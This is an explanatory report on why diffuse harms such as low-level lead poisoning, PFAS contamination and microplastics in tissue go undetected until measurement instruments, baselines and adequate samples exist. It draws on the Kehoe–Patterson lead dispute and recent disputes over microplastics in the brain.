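# Why diffuse harms go unmeasured until instruments exist to detect them

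## What a diffuse harm is and what it takes to measure one

A diffuse harm is small or rare per person, spread over many people or a long time, and hard to trace to one cause in any single case. Examples include low-level lead poisoning and the extra skin cancer caused by a thinner ozone layer. The total harm can be enormous, but each person experiences only a small share of it, mixed in with everything else that affects their life.

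Leaded petrol did diffuse harm, and it also did harm that anyone could count. Refiners mixed tetraethyl lead, a liquid, into petrol to make engines run better. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reports that in the last days of October 1924, at a Standard Oil plant at Bayway, New Jersey, five of the 49 men who worked with tetraethyl lead died and 35 others developed tremors, palsies or hallucinations. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) gives seven dead and 33 in hospital. Both counts total 40 men and differ by only two deaths, perhaps because two of the patients died later.

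*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had carried over 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) as small children, the 2015 threshold for clinical concern. Petrol was the main source for most of them. The paper put the loss at 2.6 IQ points per person on average, or about 824 million points in all. Nobody can identify the children who were harmed, because a child who scored 98 but would have scored 101 without the lead looks like any other child who scored 98. Some of the damage may not even look like damage. According to Duke Today's *20th century lead exposure damaged american mental health* (2024), McFarland and colleagues also estimate that lead shifted neuroticism and conscientiousness across the whole American population.

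In 1925, Alice Hamilton, a physician and one of the leading American authorities on lead, granted that a company might control lead inside its own plant but doubted that anyone could do the same for an entire nation, as Rosner and Markowitz report. Counting the people harmed raises the same problem, because a factory has a payroll and a sick list, while the country had no comparable records for lead.

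A diffuse harm can be clinically insignificant for each person and still be large across a population. Many studies call a chemical's effect on children "clinically insignificant", but Holtcamp (2012), in *Brain Tax*, points out that the phrase describes one child and can mislead about a population. Diffuse harm also differs from what environmental lawyers call cumulative harm, which Nelson (2025), in *Why Cumulative Environmental Problems Are Difficult and Implications for Law*, describes as the work of many different actors whose effects add up over a long period. That definition concerns the causes, whereas "diffuse" describes how the injury is spread among its victims. A harm can therefore be diffuse even when it has few sources, as with the additive in petrol, which came from a handful of companies.

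### What an instrument has to supply

Detecting a diffuse harm requires an instrument, meaning any repeatable procedure that quantifies a suspected harm. Examples include chemical detectors, surveys, school tests, and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) run on chat logs. In this report's working scheme, which is not an official standard, an instrument needs five things: a defined quantity, enough sensitivity, a baseline, a sample with a denominator, and a link from the quantity to injury. A procedure that lacks one of these will often still produce numbers, and people will quote them.

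Measuring a diffuse harm requires a defined quantity. Two neighbours who disagree about whether their street is noisy may both be right if one means the average noise over the night and the other means the loudest lorry. Metrologists, who study measurement, call the quantity in question the measurand. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* defines it as the "quantity intended to be measured", and concludes that analysts must decide what they will measure and state it at the start.

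Investigators often cannot measure a harm directly, so they measure a proxy, a quantity that is easier to observe. The estimate by McFarland and colleagues relies on two proxies. It uses blood lead as a proxy for injury to the brain and, because no accurate, nationally representative blood data exist for the years before 1976, it uses petrol as a proxy for blood lead in those years. The researchers fitted the share of children in each band of blood lead to the yearly consumption of leaded petrol from 1976 to 1993, then applied the fitted curves to consumption figures going back to 1940. The fit is close for the lowest band (R² = 0.93, where 1 would be perfect), but it comes from years when the use of leaded petrol was falling, and the researchers had to extrapolate it to years when use was rising.

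Two limits describe a method's sensitivity. The detection limit is the smallest amount the method can tell apart from nothing. The quantitation limit, which is higher, is the smallest amount it can measure reliably enough to report as a number. For example, a kitchen scale that reads in whole grams shows zero for a pinch of saffron. With a little more, the display flickers between 0 and 1, and the cook can tell something is there but can't write down a weight. Drug laboratories have to keep the two limits apart, and the European Medicines Agency's guideline on testing measurement methods, *ICH Q2(R2) Validation of analytical procedures*, lists them as separate terms. A result of "none detected" is therefore incomplete unless it includes how much the method would have missed.

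A baseline is the level that would exist without the suspected cause. A household that wants to know whether a new freezer has raised its electricity bill needs a bill from before the freezer. Even then, the rise might come from a cold month. Ruling that out is part of attribution, which means showing that the suspected cause produced the measured change.

Comparing modern children with one another cannot show how much lead they would have if nobody had put any into the environment. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now flags children above 3.5 µg/dL. According to *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*, this is the 97.5th percentile among American children aged one to five, so it identifies only those who have more lead than other children. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites an estimate of 0.016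 µg/dL for people before industry, some 200 times lower than the CDC figure. An older review, *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, sets the pre-industrial level at about a hundredth of 10 µg/dL, or roughly 0.1 µg/dL. The two estimates differ sixfold, so the baseline is uncertain, but neither could have come from measuring modern children. Memory is a poor substitute for such estimates. Nelson describes a "shifting baseline syndrome", in which younger people do not know what conditions used to be and older people forget.

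Calculating a rate of harm also requires a denominator, the total number of people, uses or conversations among which someone counts the harmful cases. Ten complaints of food poisoning are alarming if a canteen served thirty lunches but unremarkable if it served thirty thousand. The sample matters as much, since the people who complain may not resemble the people who ate.

*Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that American screening programmes between 1972 and 1975 found more than 40 µg/dL of lead in the blood of 11% of the children they tested, while results from 27 other cities gave about 17%. Neither figure describes the whole country. That requires population monitoring, which repeatedly measures a representative sample to track levels and trends across the population. Monitoring of blood lead began in 1976 with the second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey,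 a federal programme of physical examinations. By 1980 the survey had found more than 5 µg/dL in 99.8% of young children. Collections of AI incidents are still at the complaints stage. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children. Each was a discrete event that had become public, so the collection leaves out slow harms that involve no such event and gives no rate for the other harms.

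Finally, measuring a harm requires knowing how the measured quantity relates to injury. A pollen count of 80 doesn't help a hay-fever sufferer until somebody has worked out the count at which people start to sneeze. After the lead poisonings at Bayway, a New York doctor who treated 39 of the men found lead in the stools of some who had no symptoms. He had a measurement, but could only guess that such men might be poisoned without showing it.

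Half a century later, the threshold for concern about lead was still, in effect, the level at which a doctor could see something wrong. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* recounts that in the 1970s the CDC set its threshold at about 60 µg/dL, the level at which children usually begin to show visible symptoms. In 1979, Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured lead in the teeth of children who had no clinical signs of poisoning, and found that it was associated with differences in IQ, speech processing and behaviour at school. The teeth served as a proxy for past exposure, and the tests detected an injury that no examination of a single child would have revealed.

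### Three claims that need separating

The statement that diffuse harms go unmeasured until instruments exist to detect them combines three separate claims, and evidence is relevant to only two of them.

It is nearly true by definition that an unmeasured harm is unknown, so history cannot refute the claim, but people can suspect a harm they cannot measure. In October 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead oxide dust would probably hang low over busy streets, though he could not say how much there would be or how many people it would hurt. In 1925 Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said that nothing in the statistics of the large cities would justify a ban. He may well have been right about the statistics, but they could not detect a loss of a few IQ points. Nelson writes that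 change beyond human perception does not even arise as an issue for regulators. Lead did arise as an issue before the first sale, but nobody could say how large the harm would be.

The claim that instruments arrive late for identifiable reasons is different, because dates can provide evidence against it. A lag is the number of years between two named dates, so its length depends on which dates are chosen. Leaded petrol first went on sale in February 1923, and the first nationally representative blood-lead survey came 53 years later, in 1976. The lag is 56 years if it is measured to 1979 instead, because *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* finds that before then there was no convincing evidence of IQ loss at fairly low exposure. Explaining a lag means saying which of the five requirements was missing, and why. There may have been a gap in detection science, the research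 that invents, checks and maintains methods for finding harms, so that nobody yet knew how to detect this one. Or the method may have existed but nobody paid to use it, in which case the lag is evidence about budgets. If neither kind of explanation fitted the record, the claim would be wrong.

The history of lead regulation also provides evidence both for and against the claim that regulation waits for the instrument. The US Environmental Protection Agency first proposed a health-based limit on lead in petrol on 23 February 1972, seven years before Needleman's study. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* explains that the agency read the Clean Air Act as not requiring irrefutable evidence of harm. The agency did have some measurements of the body's production of heme, a component of red blood cells, but they were mostly at blood lead levels above 40 µg/dL,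 and few published studies supported the proposal.

By contrast, Bellinger and Bellinger write in *Childhood lead poisoning* that American companies put enormous quantities of lead into paint and petrol long after medical evidence had clearly shown that excessive exposure was harmful. Governments can therefore act before the decisive measurement, or fail to act on evidence they already have. Better instruments might even delay action. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's fear that ever finer quantification could become a permanent reason to put off action on harms already obvious to the people suffering them.

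### Lead, PFAS and CFCs

Three substances are the historical test cases. From 1923, refiners added a few grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon of petrol to stop "knock", the uneven burning that limits how far an engine can compress its fuel. The lead left through the exhaust, and *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* lists its effects as lower IQ and shorter attention spans in children, and high blood pressure, kidney disease and stroke in adults.

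PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals, valued because they resist breaking down and used in firefighting foam, raincoats and food packaging. They build up in water and blood, and researchers have linked them to cancer, weaker responses to vaccines and damage to human reproduction.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that began replacing ammonia and other refrigerants in the 1930s because they hardly react with anything and are not acutely poisonous. High in the atmosphere, strong sunlight breaks them apart, and the fragments destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light.

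These cases are famous because somebody eventually found the harm. They show how a discovery went and what delayed it, but not how many diffuse harms nobody has found, and any average lag calculated from them excludes harms that are still undetected. All three may also have been easier to find because they left a lasting residue that a chemist could still measure decades later, whereas a change in how people sleep or how well they concentrate leaves none.

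Passing today's checks also doesn't show that a chemical is harmless. Bowles (2022) argues in *Examining the utility of existing chemical hazard paradigms* that regulators mostly screen new chemicals for properties that caused trouble in the past, and expects some future problem to fall outside those tests. PFAS fell outside the usual screen for build-up in living tissue, which used the way a chemical divides between octanol (an oily alcohol) and water as a proxy. That proxy works for substances that collect in fat, but PFAS attach to proteins.

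The data needed for a population estimate may not exist for most substances. In 2012 the researcher David Bellinger set out to compare how much IQ American children lose to different risk factors. For each chemical, he needed to know how many children were exposed and how strongly it affected IQ. Holtcamp reports that he could find both for three environmental chemicals: lead, methylmercury and organophosphate pesticides.

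## Why small effects spread over many people disappear in the data

Even the data would not have settled Bellinger's question for a chemical with a weak enough effect. Repeated tests of the same sample give slightly different readings, and children's IQ scores vary for many reasons unrelated to chemicals. Researchers cannot detect a small effect until they can separate it from this ordinary variation, or noise.

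### Detection limits

Laboratories measure their own noise by testing blanks, which are samples they prepare like any other but without the substance they are looking for. The readings scatter around some low value, and the width of that scatter determines how small an amount the laboratory can find. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives these formulas:

detection limit = 3.3 × σ ÷ S

quantitation limit = 10 × σ ÷ S

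Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the blank readings, roughly their typical distance from the average. S is the slope of the calibration curve, which is how much the reading rises for each extra unit of the substance.

The factor of 3.3 limits both false alarms and missed detections. To keep false alarms from blanks to 5%, the laboratory needs a cut-off about 1.65 standard deviations above the average blank. Real samples must then average another 1.65 standard deviations above the cut-off, or more than 5% of them will fall below it. At 10 standard deviations, the scatter is only a tenth of the signal, so the measurement is steady enough to report as a number.

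Suppose a laboratory tests drinking water for a PFAS. Its blank readings have a standard deviation of 0.02, and the reading rises by 0.01 for each nanogram per litre (ng/L). The detection limit is 3.3 × 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 6.6 ng/L, and the quantitation limit is 20 ng/L. Both are above 4 ng/L, the standard the United States set for two PFAS in 2024, so the laboratory could not be used to enforce it. The noise in its readings is equivalent to 2 ng/L, so water at the legal limit would often give the same reading as clean water. To quantify 4 ng/L, the laboratory would have to cut the noise to a fifth or make the reading rise five times as much for each ng/L.

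Detection limits calculated from pure water can also be far too low for blood or food, where other substances weaken the signal and some of the target is lost during preparation. In *Assessing the Efficacy of Pyrolysis–Gas Chromatography–Mass Spectrometry for Nanoplastic and Microplastic Analysis*, Rauert, Charlton and colleagues (2025) added known amounts of various plastics to human blood and recovered between 7% and 109%, depending on the plastic. After correcting for these losses and the weaker signal, they found detection limits up to 20 times higher than those they had calculated with pure water.

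### Sample size

Even with perfect measurements of exposure, a researcher still has to find the injury. Suppose she compares the IQ scores of exposed and unexposed children. The number she needs in each group is:

people per group = 2 × 7.84 × σ² ÷ δ²

This time σ is the standard deviation of the outcome among people, which is 15 points for IQ, and δ (delta) is the true difference between the groups. The 7.84 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists and an 80% chance (the study's statistical power) of detecting a real one.

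The formula gives 392 children per group for detecting a loss of 3 IQ points. For a loss of 1 point it gives about 3,500, nine times as many, because it divides by the square of the loss.

A study that is too small will usually miss the effect, and will exaggerate it when it does find it. With 100 children per group, only a gap of more than 4 points counts as statistically significant. If the true loss is 1 point, the study will find such a gap about 7% of the time, and its estimate will then be more than four times the true loss.

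Detecting a small effect on a rare illness requires a much larger study. Suppose a disorder has 25 new cases per 100,000 people a year, and an exposure raises that rate by 10%. A study would need about 6.6 million people per group to detect the rise. In a city of a million, the exposure would increase the number of cases from 250 to 275 a year, but chance alone can easily move the count by 30 in either direction. Doctors in that city would have no reason to suspect anything. In a country of 300 million, the same exposure would cause 7,500 extra cases every year.

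With 3,500 children per group, enough to limit random error, the researcher could still mistake other differences between the groups for an effect of exposure. The exposed children may also be poorer or have parents with less schooling, and either difference could account for an IQ point. Adding more children would make her estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

Even a loss of 3 IQ points has a large effect at the ends of the bell curve. With an average of 100, about 2.3% of children score below 70, a common cut-off for intellectual disability. If every child loses 3 points, the share below 70 rises to 3.6%, or about 13,000 more children in every million, and the share above 130 falls from 2.3% to 1.4%.

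### When everyone is exposed

The sample-size formula applies only if the researcher can find people with different exposures. Epidemiologists usually look for causes by comparing sick people with healthy ones (a case-control study) or by following a group to see who falls ill (a cohort study). Geoffrey Rose explained in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985) that if everyone has the same exposure, neither method can identify it as a cause. These studies can reveal only the traits that make some people more susceptible. If everyone in a country smoked 20 cigarettes a day, for example, lung cancer would look like a genetic disease.

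Within Scotland, Rose found no visible relation between the softness of a town's water and its death rate from heart disease, because all Scottish water is soft. Across the United Kingdom, where hardness varies widely, towns with softer water had higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.67. Soft water may not be the cause, but researchers could not have found the association by comparing Scots only with one another.

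A major cause can look minor even where exposure varies. Michael Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* (2001) describes a study of British civil servants in which age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in lung cancer deaths, even though 95% of those deaths were among smokers. Most smokers do not die of lung cancer, so knowing that a man smokes does little to predict whether he will die of it.

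Studying only the people at highest risk can also miss most of the cases. In Rose's example of Down's syndrome, mothers aged 40 and over have the highest risk but only 13% of the affected babies. Mothers under 30 each have a very small risk, but they have half of the affected babies because there are so many more of them.

Rose's remedy was to compare whole populations, or the same population at different times. That restores the missing variation in exposure, but countries and decades differ in many other ways. Marmot adds that epidemiologists also distrust such comparisons because a country with more smokers may have more lung cancer even if the smokers aren't the ones who get it. Herbert Needleman's study of children's teeth avoided this problem by comparing individuals, but it could only compare children with more lead to children with less.

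### Mismeasured and delayed exposure

Errors in measuring exposure usually make a harmful substance look safer. A measurement's reliability is the share of the variation in recorded values that reflects real differences between people, so at a reliability of 0.5, half of the variation is error. Researchers record some children with little exposure as highly exposed, and some highly exposed children as having little exposure, which brings the average scores of the two groups closer together.

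If the errors in recorded exposure are random, the estimated slope equals the true slope multiplied by the reliability. Suppose each unit of exposure lowers IQ by 2 points. At a reliability of 0.5, the estimated loss will be 1 point per unit, and the study will need twice as many people to detect it. Halving the slope would by itself quadruple the required sample, but the errors also widen the range of recorded exposures, which makes a slope easier to detect and reduces the increase to a doubling. Errors that are not random can bias the estimate in either direction. For example, sick people may search their memories harder for something to blame.

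Vandenberg, Rayasam and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing systemic problems with exposure assessments to protect the public's health*, describe how errors in measuring exposure arise. A city may have only a few air monitors, although pollution varies from block to block and even with height, so that children breathe different air from adults. One blood or urine sample is often enough to measure exposure to a persistent chemical, but a chemical that leaves the body quickly may require several. Vandenberg and colleagues also object to regulators telling a contaminated community not to worry because the chemical has no known hazards, which they write "confuses ignorance of harm with the absence of harm".

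A study that follows people for five years cannot detect a disease that takes twenty years to develop, however many people it enrols. By the time the disease appears, some participants will have moved house or changed jobs, and the chemical may have left their bodies. Researchers then have to reconstruct old exposures from records and memories, which further lowers the reliability of the data.

When exposure is growing, a delay also makes today's evidence out of date. In a March 2026 presentation, *Micro- and Nanoplastics and Human Health*, the toxicologist Matthew Campen notes that production of new plastic doubles every 14 years and that plastic takes decades to break down into tiny particles. If the breakdown took 28 years, the particles forming today would come from plastic made when factories produced a quarter as much. Even if production stopped tomorrow, the yearly supply of new particles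 would keep growing for 28 years.

### False detection

Researchers can also find harms that do not exist, sometimes by chance. Suppose 10 chemicals out of 100 are harmful and a separate study tests each one, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power. The studies will identify 8 of the harmful chemicals and wrongly flag 4 or 5 of the harmless ones. If the effects are small and the power drops to 20%, the studies will identify only 2 of the harmful chemicals, and most of the chemicals they flag will be harmless.

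Larger studies can detect smaller effects, but they cannot correct a method that mistakes one substance for another. This is the main criticism of studies that report microplastics, small fragments of plastic, in human blood, placentas, testes and brains. *Bioaccumulation of microplastics in decedent human brains* (Nihart, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median brain sample from people who died in New Mexico contained 3,345 micrograms of plastic per gram of tissue in 2016 and 4,917 in 2024, a rise of 47%. The 2024 figure is almost 0.5% of the tissue by weight, or roughly 7 grams for a whole brain if the rest resembles the sampled part.

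To get these figures, the team dissolved the tissue in potassium hydroxide, separated out the remaining solids in a centrifuge, and heated them until they broke into small molecules. A machine identified only these molecules, so the analyst had to infer which material they came from. About three quarters of the plastic reported in the brain was polyethylene, a long chain of carbon atoms. Fats also contain long carbon chains and break into many of the same molecules, so any fat that survives the potassium hydroxide can be mistaken for polyethylene.

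Rauert and colleagues had published a test for this error ten days before the brain study appeared. They estimated the amount of polyethylene separately from several of its fragments and checked whether the estimates agreed. When they added polyethylene to blood, the ratios between the estimates ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. In blood from eight volunteers, the ratios ranged from 0.02 to 4.1, which meant that much of the signal probably came from something other than polyethylene. Subtracting the blanks could not correct the error, because the blanks were pure water and contained no fat. They concluded that the method was unsuitable for measuring polyethylene or PVC in biological samples.

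They also estimated how much plastic a person would have to take in to produce a given reading. For PET, the plastic in drinks bottles, one of their detection limits in blood was 12 micrograms per millilitre, or 60 milligrams in all of a person's blood. To reach that level, a person would need to take in at least 7 grams of tiny PET particles every day, based on published figures for how much plastic the gut absorbs and how fast blood clears it. This estimate is rough because those figures come from other kinds of particle, but it would have to be too high by a very large factor for such a reading to be believable.

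Monikh, Materić and colleagues (2025), in *Matters arising*, applied the point about fat to the brain study. According to the study's figures, an average of more than 5% of the brain tissue survived the potassium hydroxide, and over 10% survived in several samples. The brain is much fattier than the liver or kidneys, which could explain why it seemed to contain the most plastic. Fat might also explain the apparent rise in plastic since 2016, which occurred in the brain and liver but not in the kidneys, because obesity adds fat to the same two organs and not to the kidneys. The critics also found no report of procedural blanks, which would have measured how much plastic the laboratory was adding.

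The critics' argument about space is weaker. They calculated that each gram of brain would have to hold about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ flakes of polyethylene and doubted that there was room. The number is so large only because the flakes are so small, and together they would fill less than 1% of the tissue's volume. The critics also based the calculation on about 10,000 micrograms of plastic per gram, at least twice the medians they quote.

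Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) reports in *Microplastics in the brain* that staff cut the organs on polyethylene boards, kept the brains in plastic buckets, and used plastic centrifuge tubes. BfR concludes that there is some initial evidence of plastic in brains but that the reported amounts are implausibly high. It also raises a difficulty for the critics, because it does not think a difference in fat could explain why twelve brains from people with dementia averaged 27,215 micrograms per gram, more than five times the average for the 2024 group.

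Campen, the brain study's senior author, now concedes much of the criticism. In a presentation, he acknowledges that fats produce a signal similar to polyethylene's in the machine and that polyethylene was over-represented in the results. He reports that a harsher digestion of new samples from people with dementia gave lower concentrations but consistent trends. He also says that polypropylene, another plastic, increased over time and that its identifying fragment has no known source in human tissue.

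The polypropylene result is better evidence of a rise than the polyethylene totals. A method that overstates every sample by the same factor still shows the correct trend, but an error that grows with the fat in the sample can create a false one. However, polypropylene could have entered the samples if collection or storage changed between 2016 and 2024.

Dušan Materić, who co-wrote the critique, called the brain paper "a joke", according to Fortune (2026). Campen himself writes in his slides that "skepticism remains warranted" about the evidence on human health.

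Contamination is also a concern in other microplastics research. Uppu, Peijnenburg and Hays (2024), in *Comment on*, objected that a study of microplastics in human and dog testes gave no details of blanks or detection limits. McNeil and Clough (2026), in *Scientists may be overestimating the amount of microplastics in the environment*, attribute some inflated counts to laboratory gloves.

More positive results will not settle whether people have plastic in their brains. *Healthy mice show resilience to chronic nano- and microplastic exposure* cites a survey of 156 samples from patients with brain tumours and 35 from healthy brains, nearly all of which gave signals associated with plastic. Researchers would expect that result if everyone had plastic in their brain, but also if every sample had been contaminated with plastic before analysis, or if fat in the samples had produced the signals.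 *The human microplastic burden and brain health* (2026) says that the field still has no broadly accepted gold standard for measurement. In September 2026, The Transmitter's *Measuring plastic in the brain* reported that the methods were improving, but also quoted Materić's complaint that researchers were publishing papers without "sufficient quality control".

PFAS research went through a similar stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology warns in *Finding PFAS Wherever They're Hiding* that some of the most alarming PFAS studies used methods that can overestimate concentrations. Eggs, for instance, contain a bile acid that a laboratory can easily mistake for certain PFAS. A US Food and Drug Administration scientist's preliminary finding of high PFAS levels in chocolate cake made headlines, but the agency's follow-up tests detected none. Some laboratory equipment, including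 Teflon tape, also contains PFAS and can contaminate samples.

Around 2008, laboratories measuring PFAS in the same material could differ by several hundred percent. NIST began selling reference materials, such as fish and human plasma with known PFAS content, so that any laboratory could check its results against the listed values. Over several years, the typical disagreement fell to about 40%. Microplastics researchers have far fewer reference materials. When Rauert and colleagues wanted nano-sized particles to test their method, they could buy only two kinds of plastic, neither of them polyethylene.

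## Finding a baseline when everyone is contaminated: lead

By the 1930s, scientists could detect lead in ordinary people, but they had no uncontaminated people to compare them with. So for about thirty years, most of these scientists assumed the common level was natural.

### Kehoe's normal level

In the mid-1920s, leading specialists believed that only people who worked with lead had any in their bodies. In *Lead Pollution*, the geochemist Clair Patterson attributes this belief to their methods, which could barely detect lead in anyone who was not badly contaminated. Robert Kehoe, a physician at the University of Cincinnati whose laboratory the lead industry financed, used more sensitive methods and found lead in ordinary people's food, blood and urine. But the greater sensitivity could not show how the lead had got there.

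In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, Needleman (1998) traces Kehoe's mistake to his comparison groups. General Motors hired Kehoe after men died making tetraethyl lead at its plant in Dayton, Ohio. He compared men who handled the compound with others at the same plant who did not, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead was a "normal" part of the human body. When critics objected that the whole plant was contaminated, he tested people in a farming village outside Mexico City. They had lead in their bodies too, but they cooked in and ate from lead-glazed pottery.

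Kehoe explained his position in full in a series of lectures, *The Metabolism of Lead in Man in Health and Disease* (1961). He counted people as normal if they were not definitely ill and had no occupational or other special exposure to lead. Ten such adults averaged about 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood (nearly the same figure in µg/dL). A driver in Los Angeles traffic could count as normal under this definition, because exposure shared by all the other drivers was not special.

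Kehoe hoped to find a place without lead. He considered a remote coral island, but gave up on it when he found that coral collects lead from sea water. His table lists 0.02 milligrams of lead per litre for the Caribbean and the Pacific, but according to a footnote this was the limit of his method's sensitivity, so the figure was only an upper bound. Later, cleaner measurements showed less than a thousandth of that concentration at the surface of the open Pacific.

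Kehoe also argued that the body copes with ordinary amounts of lead because it gets rid of about as much as it takes in. His ten volunteers swallowed an average of 0.21 milligrams a day in food and drink, and their faeces contained 0.22 milligrams. Patterson objected that Kehoe had not measured the lead they inhaled and had assumed that they stored none of it. Even a perfect balance would not show that the lead was harmless, because intake and output can be equal whether the body holds very little lead or nearly enough to poison it.

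Kehoe put the danger point at 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood for both children and adults, because he had never seen anyone get lead poisoning at a level clearly below that. Ordinary Americans had less than half as much, so he concluded that the public's absorption of lead was "attended by no hazard". He also judged that an adult could probably swallow 0.6 milligrams of lead a day for life without harm. He based that estimate partly on one man, who had taken an extra 0.3 milligrams a day for a little over a year without a measurable rise in his blood lead.

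Kehoe counted people as poisoned only if a doctor could see that they were sick, and he used the blood result to support or reject the diagnosis. Eighty micrograms may have been a fair estimate of the level at which people became visibly ill, but a child who had lost a few IQ points at 40 micrograms could never have appeared in his records as a case. Patterson called this method circular. Kehoe himself had warned against using the illness to define the blood level while using the blood level to define the illness, but he thought investigators could do it safely if they held the other variables constant. He also conceded that further research might find toxic effects that nobody could yet recognise.

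Contaminated comparison groups also make injuries harder to find. *Neuropsychological dysfunction in children with chronic low-level lead absorption* (1975) compared 46 symptom-free children, whose blood lead averaged 48 µg/dL, with 78 controls. All the children lived within about 6.6 kilometres of a large lead smelter, and the controls averaged 27 µg/dL, nearly eight times the level at which the CDC now flags a child. The children with more lead still did worse on the part of the IQ test that uses puzzles and patterns, but the comparison could not show how much lead had lowered the controls' scores.

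If every 10 µg/dL of blood lead lowered a child's IQ by 2 points, the high-lead children would have lost 9.6 points and the controls 5.4, so the measured gap would be only 4.2. Detecting it would take about five times as many children as a study with lead-free controls. Critics of leaded petrol therefore had little chance of meeting Kehoe's 1925 demand that they show an actual hazard before anyone withdrew the fuel (Nriagu, 1998, *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*).

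### Isotope dilution and the clean room

Patterson began studying lead because he wanted to know the age of the Earth. Uranium-238 decays into lead-206 and uranium-235 into lead-207, both at known rates, so the lead in a rock can be used to date it. Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out* recounts how he used the lead in a meteorite to date the Earth to 4.55 billion years, in a 1956 paper. The amounts of lead he measured were so small that a little dust could ruin a result.

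His main instrument was a mass spectrometer, which gives atoms an electric charge and sends them through a magnetic field. The field bends the paths of lighter atoms more sharply, and this separates an element's isotopes, the versions of it that differ in weight. The machine measures the ratio between two isotopes much more accurately than the total amount of either. To get from the ratio to the amount, chemists use a technique called isotope dilution:

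1. Add a known amount of one isotope, called the spike, to the sample and mix them thoroughly.
2. Extract the lead and measure the ratio between two of its isotopes.
3. Calculate how much ordinary lead the sample must have contained to produce that ratio.

Ordinary lead contains roughly twice as many atoms of lead-208 as of lead-206. Suppose a chemist adds 30 trillion atoms of pure lead-206 to a sample, and the machine then finds half as many atoms of lead-208 as of lead-206. If the sample started with *x* trillion atoms of lead-206, it also had 2*x* trillion of lead-208, so:

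2*x* ÷ (*x* + 30) = 0.5

This gives *x* = 10, which means the sample held 10 trillion atoms of lead-206 and 20 trillion of lead-208. Those two isotopes make up about three quarters of ordinary lead, so the total was about 40 trillion atoms, or 14 nanograms.

The chemist can spill half of the mixture and still get the right answer, because the spill removes the same share of each isotope and leaves the ratio unchanged. The method does not correct for contamination. If dust adds another 40 trillion atoms of ordinary lead, the ratio rises to 0.8 and the calculated amount doubles.

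Contamination matters most when the sample contains very little lead. Suppose the air, glassware and chemicals in a laboratory add 100 nanograms of lead to every sample. Ten grams of a typical American's blood in the 1960s held about 2,500 nanograms, so the result would be 4% too high. A piece of old ice that held 1 nanogram would appear to hold 101. A laboratory could therefore measure the lead in Americans' blood fairly well but be unable to measure anything close to a natural level.

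Patterson built a room where he could measure lead without contaminating his samples. Needleman describes filtered air, researchers in gowns and masks, and water and chemicals from which Patterson had removed the lead. Patterson redistilled the chemicals himself because he did not trust the purity of commercial ones.

### Patterson's estimate of the natural level

In 1965 Patterson published "Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man" in the *Archives of Environmental Health*. Needleman reports that Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publication because he thought Patterson should be allowed to display his faults.

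Patterson had no uncontaminated people to measure either, so he calculated how much lead they would have contained. Plants take up calcium from the soil and leave behind most of the rarer heavy metals, and animals filter their food in a similar way. He could not observe how well they naturally kept out lead, because industrial lead had already reached them. Instead he looked at how much scarcer barium, another heavy metal, became relative to calcium at each step from soil to plant to animal.

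Calcium is about 2,000 times as abundant as lead in soil. Patterson estimated, by analogy with barium, that calcium would be 12,000 times as abundant as lead in uncontaminated plants and 500,000 times in uncontaminated mammals. An adult's body contains about a kilogram of calcium, so it should naturally contain about 2 milligrams of lead. The average American had about 200 milligrams, or 100 times as much. Patterson checked the estimate against the amounts of other metals in the body, but it remained an inference from chemistry.

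Caltech's *Lead*, a summary from October 1965, gives his estimates of how much lead a person absorbed each day:

| Source | Natural conditions (µg/day) | American city, 1965 (µg/day) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| Air | 0.004 | 10 |
| Tobacco (1½ packs a day) | none | 10 |

People swallowed far more lead than they inhaled, but Patterson estimated that the body absorbs only about 5% of the lead in food and about 40% of the lead that reaches the lungs. An adult breathes roughly 20 cubic metres of air a day, so the table implies about 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of natural air and a little over 1 microgram in a city. WHO's *Air Quality Guidelines* (2001) give a similar natural level, 0.0006. Kehoe's averages for four American cities ranged from 1.2 to 5.2, so the two men broadly agreed about how much lead was in the air, but they disagreed about how much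 of it was natural.

Patterson also had evidence of where the lead came from. Ores from different places have different mixtures of lead isotopes, and smelting, refining and burning don't change the mixture. He and his colleagues found the same mixture in Los Angeles air, San Diego petrol, and snow from a remote slope of Mount Lassen in northern California. Lead from prehistoric sediment off the Californian coast had a different mixture. The match could not prove that all the lead in the snow had come from petrol, since manufacturers might have used the same ores for other products. But Patterson estimated that leaded petrol put about 100 times as much absorbable lead into the air as coal ash and paint dust combined.

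Snow in northern Greenland later gave Patterson a baseline he could measure, because each year's snowfall buries the last. He reports that lead in the snow was already 25 times the natural level at the start of the Industrial Revolution. It rose to 150 times the natural level by about 1940, then tripled in two decades. Kehoe had found no sign that Americans were taking in more lead than twenty years earlier, and suspected that they were taking in less. But his data covered only a few decades, during which the methods had changed, and he acknowledged that cleaner sampling might explain some of the apparent fall.

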